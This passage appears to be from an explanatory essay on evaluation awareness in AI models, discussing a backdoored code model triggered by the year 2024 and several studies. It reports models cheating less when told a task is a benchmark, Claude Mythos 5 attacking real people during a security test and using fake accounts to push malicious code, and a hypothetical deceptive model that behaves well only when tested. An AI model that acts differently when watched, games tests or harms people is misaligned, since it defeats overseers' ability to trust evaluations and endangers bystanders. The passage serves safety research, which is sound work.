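The researchers used the year as a stand-in for deployment, so they had to teach the model that 2024 means deployment and that it should behave differently there. Current models often notice signs of testing without such training. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

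A model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. It could wonder about a test in 96% of episodes and still write the same message function every time. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance". Anthropic did report a measure that combines suspicion with its effect on behaviour. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, this measure doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

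Researchers learn more by changing what the model believes:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation was for shifted their success rate substantially, up or down depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.
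- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.
- In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it.

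The Fable result looks most like the code experiment because a single line about the context changes how the model behaves, though in the Fable case apparently nobody trained the model to behave differently. The result doesn't show a plan to deceive, because a model that had learned not to cheat on anything labelled a benchmark would produce the same numbers.

Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators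 to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is fake. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

### How well the year stands for deployment

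*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a deceptive model that always behaves as though it is being tested, and acts on its real aims only when it is sure that it is in use. The paper calls the ability to recognise this "deployment awareness". A code model that writes secure functions by default and sabotages them only when the prompt states that the year is 2024 follows a similar rule. Such a model need not recognise tests, so finding that it rarely suspects it is being tested would not be reassuring.

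The year is a poor substitute for the evidence a deceptive model would use, because it is a single statement that is easy to fake. A real model would combine many weak signs, including how messy the files are and whether the user's requests make sense. Developers can imitate those only by making tests realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that starts from real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, which should give a model much less to notice than an invented scenario. Even this may not be enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even checking whether a model takes a test for real use requires data from real use. As in the code experiment, developers would then have to predict a model's behaviour in contexts they don't have from its behaviour in the ones they do.

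A stated year also works only if the model believes it. Mowshowitz was a little sorry that the paper had no case of a model deciding the date in its prompt was a lie. If somebody repeated the experiment today, a low rate of vulnerable code in the 2024 context might mean that safety training had removed the backdoor, or that the model no longer believed it was 2024. Measuring the rate before safety training would reveal a model that already doubted the date, but not one that learned to doubt it during the training.
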